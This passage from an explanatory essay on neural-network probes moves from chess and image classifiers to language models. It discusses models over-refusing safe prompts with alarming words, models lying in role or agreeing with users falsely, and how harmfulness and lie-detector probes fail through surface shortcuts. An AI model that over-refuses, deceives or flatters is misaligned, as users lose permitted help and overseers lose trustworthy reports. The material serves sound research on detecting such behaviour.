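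The loss for the five pawns was not statistically significant. This result is also a check on the method, because it suggests that discarding positions does little harm in itself.

The retrained networks had changed in mostly sensible ways. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a simple model to estimate how much each network values each piece. The network trained without queen advantages valued the queen about half a pawn less than before, and the one trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop. The one trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight. Training without the rook pair made little difference to the value of the second rook.

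### Comparing the chess probes with playing strength

Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the second layer of the regular network with a ridge classifier, LightGBM and a small neural network, trained on a million positions. The probes were most accurate for queen advantage and least accurate for the five pawns, which is reassuring. But accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered the Elo rating by about twice as much.

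They compared the Elo losses with three probe measurements: plain accuracy on the regular network, the drop in accuracy from the regular network to the one retrained without the concept, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network.

| Probe | Accuracy | Drop after retraining | Gain over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge (linear) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| LightGBM | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
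| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

These correlations are very uncertain because they cover only six concepts. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 is about −0.2 to 0.97, and for 0.92 it is about 0.43 to 0.99. The differences between the three types of probe are too small to mean much.

Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each concept's Elo loss from a line fitted to the other five. With plain accuracy, their predictions were off by 8.8 to 9.8 points on average. Guessing the average loss of the other five concepts, without the probes, would give an error of 10.2 points, so plain accuracy barely helped. The gain over an untrained network did no better, with errors of 8.9 to 10.5 points. Using the drop after retraining reduced the error to between 3.7 and 5.8 points.

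The drop is therefore the best of the three measurements, and Pálsson and Björnsson recommend it where retraining is possible. Its practical value is limited, though, because anyone who has retrained the network can measure its performance directly and doesn't need a probe to predict it.

Retraining also has weaknesses as a test of use. Removing positions that contain a concept also removes whatever tends to occur with it, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have removed other valuable concepts. The new network may also compensate, for example by relying more on another feature, and the Elo loss would then understate how much the original network depended on the concept. Strictly, the Elo loss measures how useful examples of the concept are in training. Only an intervention on the original network can show whether its output depends on its own representation of the bishop pair.

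For the traffic signs, this test is no help with "octagonal" either, because it would discard the whole class "stop".

### A concept in use that a linear probe understates

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested probes on a network that certainly used the concept. They trained an autoencoder on chess positions. It compressed the 768 numbers describing a board into 32, then reconstructed the board from those with 99.7% accuracy. During training, they probed both the 32 numbers and the reconstruction for whether White has a queen and whether White's queen is on its starting square.

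The later layers have only the 32 numbers to work from, so any information in the reconstruction must be present in those numbers. As training went on, probes on the reconstruction kept improving or stayed at 100%. The linear probe on the 32 numbers improved at first, then got worse. The neural-network probe on the same numbers followed the results on the reconstruction much more closely.

The autoencoder had to use information about the queen to put it back on the right square, so the linear probe's falling score didn't mean that the network was losing the concept or had stopped using it. The information had probably moved into a form that a flat boundary couldn't separate. Stockfish's network is small and may compress its concepts in a similar way, so it is worth including a non-linear probe when testing a narrow layer.

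### Lemons, tomatoes and two explanations

An experimenter can also change the input, rather than the activations, until the output changes, and track how the probes' outputs change. In an exploratory experiment from 2024, researchers used CLIP's image encoder to train a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable. At each layer, they trained a linear probe for each concept, including "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid". They then altered photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier gave a different answer.

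When the answer changed from "lemon" to "tomato", the late-layer probe for "ovaloid" fell and the one for "sphere" rose. When it changed from "lemon" to "banana", the probe for "yellow" did not change. The probes would behave the same way if they were detecting only the class, so these results don't show that the classifier recognises fruit by shape and colour, or that the altered pixels made it represent the lemon as round.

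| Output changes from | Late-layer probes | If the network uses shape and colour | If the probes read the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon to tomato | "Ovaloid" falls, "sphere" rises | The lemon now seems round, so the answer is "tomato" | Lemons are usually oval and tomatoes usually round |
| Lemon to banana | "Yellow" stays put | The colour already fits a banana | Lemons and bananas are both yellow |

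Comparing layers doesn't show which explanation is right either. The "sphere" probe did not react in the first layer or in a middle one, which could mean that the network works out shape late, or that it works out the class late. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues tested other image networks in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) and found that such changes disturb the deepest layers most, along directions that depend mainly on the new class. This makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but a direction specific to "tomato" could still include roundness.

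To separate the explanations, the experimenter has to vary shape while keeping the class the same. Plum tomatoes are oval, so the experimenter could run the existing probes on photographs of plum tomatoes and round tomatoes. If the "ovaloid" probe gives similar results for both kinds, it has probably been detecting the class, and its fall in the lemon experiment is no evidence about shape.

If the probe does tell them apart, it detects shape or something correlated with shape, but the network may still not use that information. The experimenter next trains a new probe to separate round from oval tomatoes, without any lemons, so that its direction can't be the difference between lemons and tomatoes. The experimenter then shifts the late-layer activations of unaltered lemon photographs along this direction, from oval towards round, by the average distance between the two kinds of tomato. As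 a control, the experimenter also shifts the same activations by the same amount along a direction that separates tomatoes with a visible stem from those without.

If the network uses shape at that layer, the first shift should raise the scores for round fruit, such as tomatoes and oranges, relative to the score for lemons, and should do so clearly more than the placebo does. If the two shifts have similar effects, the network probably doesn't use the shape information in this late layer. The test is then worth repeating in earlier layers, where the network may have used shape before it determined the class.

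## Applying the distinction to language-model probes

The fruit classifier has 36 output classes, so an experimenter can list them and count how often each occurs with "ovaloid". A language model generates text one token at a time and has too many possible answers to list. The experimenter therefore has to decide which target a concept is supposed to settle before calling the concept trivial.

### What takes the place of the output class

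In a language model, the next token is the closest match to an output class, because the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step, much as an image classifier scores every category. But the vocabulary is large, and different tokens can begin answers that mean the same thing. Experimenters interested in behaviour often group whole answers instead, most simply into refusals and attempts to help. They can also define classes by a property, such as "false" or "toxic", that a person or a second model judges once the answer is complete.

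A probe that reads the prompt has to predict such properties before the answer exists. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) uses probes this way, for example to predict an answer's length from the activations that produce its first token. Models often choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may get both true and false answers. In that case, the share of false answers among several samples is a better label for the prompt than the truth of a single answer.

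Whether a request is harmful is a fact about the input. It corresponds to the true label of an image, while a refusal corresponds to the network's output.

### One word and three targets

*XSTest* (2023) tests language models on safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in "kill the lights". The paper attributes the resulting refusals to overfitting on those words. The table gives invented counts for a model with this fault.

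| Invented requests | Number | Harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word "kill" | 100 | 60 | 98 |
| Without it | 900 | 140 | 142 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 240 |

The word "kill" is a trivial concept for refusal because its presence reduces uncertainty about whether the model will refuse from 0.80 bits to 0.14. It is non-trivial for harmfulness because 40 of the 100 requests containing it are innocent questions, such as how to kill a frozen program. The word triples the probability that a request is harmful, from 20% to 60%, but raises uncertainty about harmfulness from 0.72 bits to 0.97.

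The word is also non-trivial for the next token. Suppose 55 of the 98 refusals begin with "I" and 43 with "Sorry", while the two helpful answers begin with "To". That leaves 1.11 bits of uncertainty about the first token, although a refusal is nearly certain.

The choice of target also changes the class-only baseline. Suppose the model refuses 190 of the 200 harmful requests and 50 of the 800 harmless ones. A probe for harmfulness that detected only whether the model will refuse would be right on 190 + 750 = 940 of the 1,000 requests. An accuracy of 94% would therefore not be evidence that the probe detects harmfulness. Its accuracy on the 60 requests where refusal and harmfulness don't match would be much more informative.

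*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in a model's activations. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make the models refuse without changing that judgement.

In their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers describe taking harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused, then checking which other requests had similar activations. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, they grouped by refusal. An experimenter who reads the wrong token may therefore train a refusal probe on harmfulness labels.

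### Tracing what feeds the probe and what feeds the next token

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, from August 2026, compared the computations that produce a probe's score with those that produce the next token. It used two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each of four concepts, the researchers drew 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples and held out a fifth for validation. The probe's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations.

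- For toxicity, the examples were pairs of toxic sentences and detoxified versions.
- For sentiment, they were positive and negative film reviews.
- For reasoning, they were questions that require several steps and questions that require a single fact.
- For truthfulness, they were true and false statements about cities, translations and other facts.

To trace the computations, the researchers replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a model that approximates that part's output as a sum of features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they worked backwards from the probe's score, and separately from the next token's score, to estimate how much each feature had contributed. In each tracing, they kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect. Some of these features appeared only in the probe's tracing, some only in the token's, and some in both.

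The researchers removed each group in turn on 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the results for Gemma. Each probe has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Concept (probe accuracy) | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Next tokens changed | Score without token-only features | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (90.0%) | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
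| Sentiment (80.1%) | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning (87.6%) | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness (88.2%) | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

Removing the probe-only features made the toxicity and sentiment scores collapse but never changed the next token. Removing the token-only features had the opposite effect. The separation was weaker for reasoning and truthfulness, whose scores moved only about a quarter of the way to zero. In the truthfulness test, a quarter of the next tokens also changed.

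A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that the concept determines the next word. The paper also concludes that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits, but its counts do not support this. Between 46% and 60% of the features behind each Gemma probe also contributed to the next token. Removing these shared features cut the truthfulness score by 93% and changed 67% of the tokens. The method is also biased towards finding separation, because it counts a feature as probe-only if its estimated effect on the token was too small to make the list. The removals confirm that those estimates were good, but they are weaker evidence of how separate the two computations are as a whole.

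The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. When a prompt contains a report that quotes an insult, the model may output "removed" as the next word whether or not it has detected the insult. Detecting it could still affect whether the model refuses a request or the tone of a later paragraph, but the experiment did not test either.

The results from Llama are mixed. Removing probe-only features never changed the next token, and removing token-only features always did. But the truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, and removing its roughly 11 exclusive features did not change its score. For sentiment, the removal moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, overshooting zero instead of erasing the signal. The separation held best for toxicity, which both models' probes detected with about 90% accuracy. Two models of this size are too few to establish that the separation holds in larger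 ones, especially for truthfulness, where the smaller model had barely any signal to trace.

The tracing also showed some of the wording that the probes relied on. Much of the toxicity score came from two first-layer features that respond to slurs and expletives. This is reasonable, because slurs are part of what makes a sentence toxic. The most informative sentiment feature is harder to defend, because it was active in 87 of 100 prompts, about equally for good and bad reviews, and apparently marked the style of film reviews. One truthfulness feature responded to place names, which are common in statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin".

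Another problem with the reasoning probe was that all its positive examples came from one collection of questions and all its negative examples from another, so a question's source settled its label. One feature, which responded to phrases such as "formal or casual", appeared in the tracings of 71 reasoning prompts and no single-fact prompts. It may have been detecting the wording of one collection's questions.

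### Harmful requests and the collections they come from

Probes for harmful requests often have the same problem, because researchers tend to take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how this affects probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained linear and other simple classifiers on the models' activations, usually those at the last token of the last layer. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training collections, but flagged between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests from two collections they had not seen.

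Three further tests pointed to surface wording:

- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was also more than 95% accurate on most of the training collections.
- The researchers replaced the harmful content of requests and kept the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly passed only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes passed 83% to 100%.
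- On safe prompts with alarming words, taken from XSTest, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

These results are strong evidence against the probes, but Wang and colleagues go too far in calling superficial learning "inherent to the probing paradigm". In their training data, the form of a request predicted its label almost as well as its meaning did, so the probes could learn to predict the labels without using the meaning. The models did have information about the meaning, since three of them classified at least 96.5% of the requests in each collection correctly when asked directly.

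Training on more collections helps. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections containing about 105,000 prompts and trained a linear probe on all but one collection at a time, counting two similar collections as one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the held-out collections. The drop was serious but far from a collapse, ranging from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

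The same probe can look very different when judged by AUROC and by detection rate. In the two unseen collections used by Wang and colleagues, Fomin's Llama probe flagged 90.8% of the AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of the HarmBench requests. Unlike AUROC, the detection rate depends on a fixed threshold, which may suit one collection and not another.

Eleven of Fomin's 17 test collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to determine the label. A second linear probe correctly identified a prompt's collection 89.1% of the time. Collection identity is therefore a likely shortcut, but the evidence that it caused the drop is incomplete. The drop also occurred on collections that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the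 same information.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) later improved transfer by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction told the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and the probe read the activations at the end of it. In three models, average AUROC on held-out collections rose by 0.6 to 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. For Llama on HarmBench, it rose from 81 to 91.

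Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining either letter, worked about as well as using the labels "malicious" and "benign" in the two models with a clear gain. The improvement therefore can't come from words about attacks in the instruction, since it contains none. David and Fomin show only that their probe ranks unfamiliar requests better, and they do not claim that it reads harmfulness.

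### Truth, negation and obedience

Truthfulness data can also contain shortcuts. The current version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, pairs each question with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including negation, hedging and length. It identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions.

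They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of nine models and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of TruthfulQA's true answers. Accuracy ranged from 27% to 63%, and five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing. Removing the most revealing pairs from the training data improved eight of the nine, while removing the same number of random pairs did not have the same effect overall. But after the revealing pairs were removed, the classifiers were only 48% to 67% accurate on ordinary new questions, so even good style controls do not guarantee that a probe has found truth.

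Testing a probe on negated statements is a simple way to check what it has learned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they consistently ranked false negated statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would behave this way, because it would give the false statement "Paris is not in France" a high score. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negation well.

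Lie detectors face a harder problem, because obedience and honesty usually go together in their training data. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and then in a role, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, that led it to give false answers. The study counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

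In the original data, the role instructions determine the label, since only answers given in a role are false. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same role instructions. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one followed it. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

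| Training data for the probe | Different instructions | Same role instructions | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

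A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranked obedient wrong answers above disobedient correct ones. The first four probes all did this, but two of them still worked well under the role instructions. Obedience therefore can't explain every failure. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under the role instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. Its training data included questions where the model was told to answer wrongly, so the obedient answer was false. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because the training data separated truth from obedience. Its scores under the role instructions, which stayed above 0.9 on all three models in both versions of the test, are better evidence because its training data included no roles.

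### When truth and deception probes transfer

Findings on whether truth probes transfer across tasks seem to conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task fail on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

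Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the user had asked it to play a dishonest person. But one probe trained on all the data did well in every case. So there is a direction that works across these cases, but training on a single kind of truth often fails to find it.

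Deception probes show a similar pattern. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on others, such as hiding insider trading. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations nearly matched one trained on the new scenarios. The researchers chose those components using labels from the new scenarios, so the result shows that transferable information was present, but not that an experimenter could find it without such labels. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception. In their tests, a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after testing improved it by 0.108.

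Transfer is evidence about what a probe detects, but it does not show whether the model uses the same direction. Ying and colleagues tested this by pushing activations along their truth directions. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore answer without relying on the direction that detects truth most widely.
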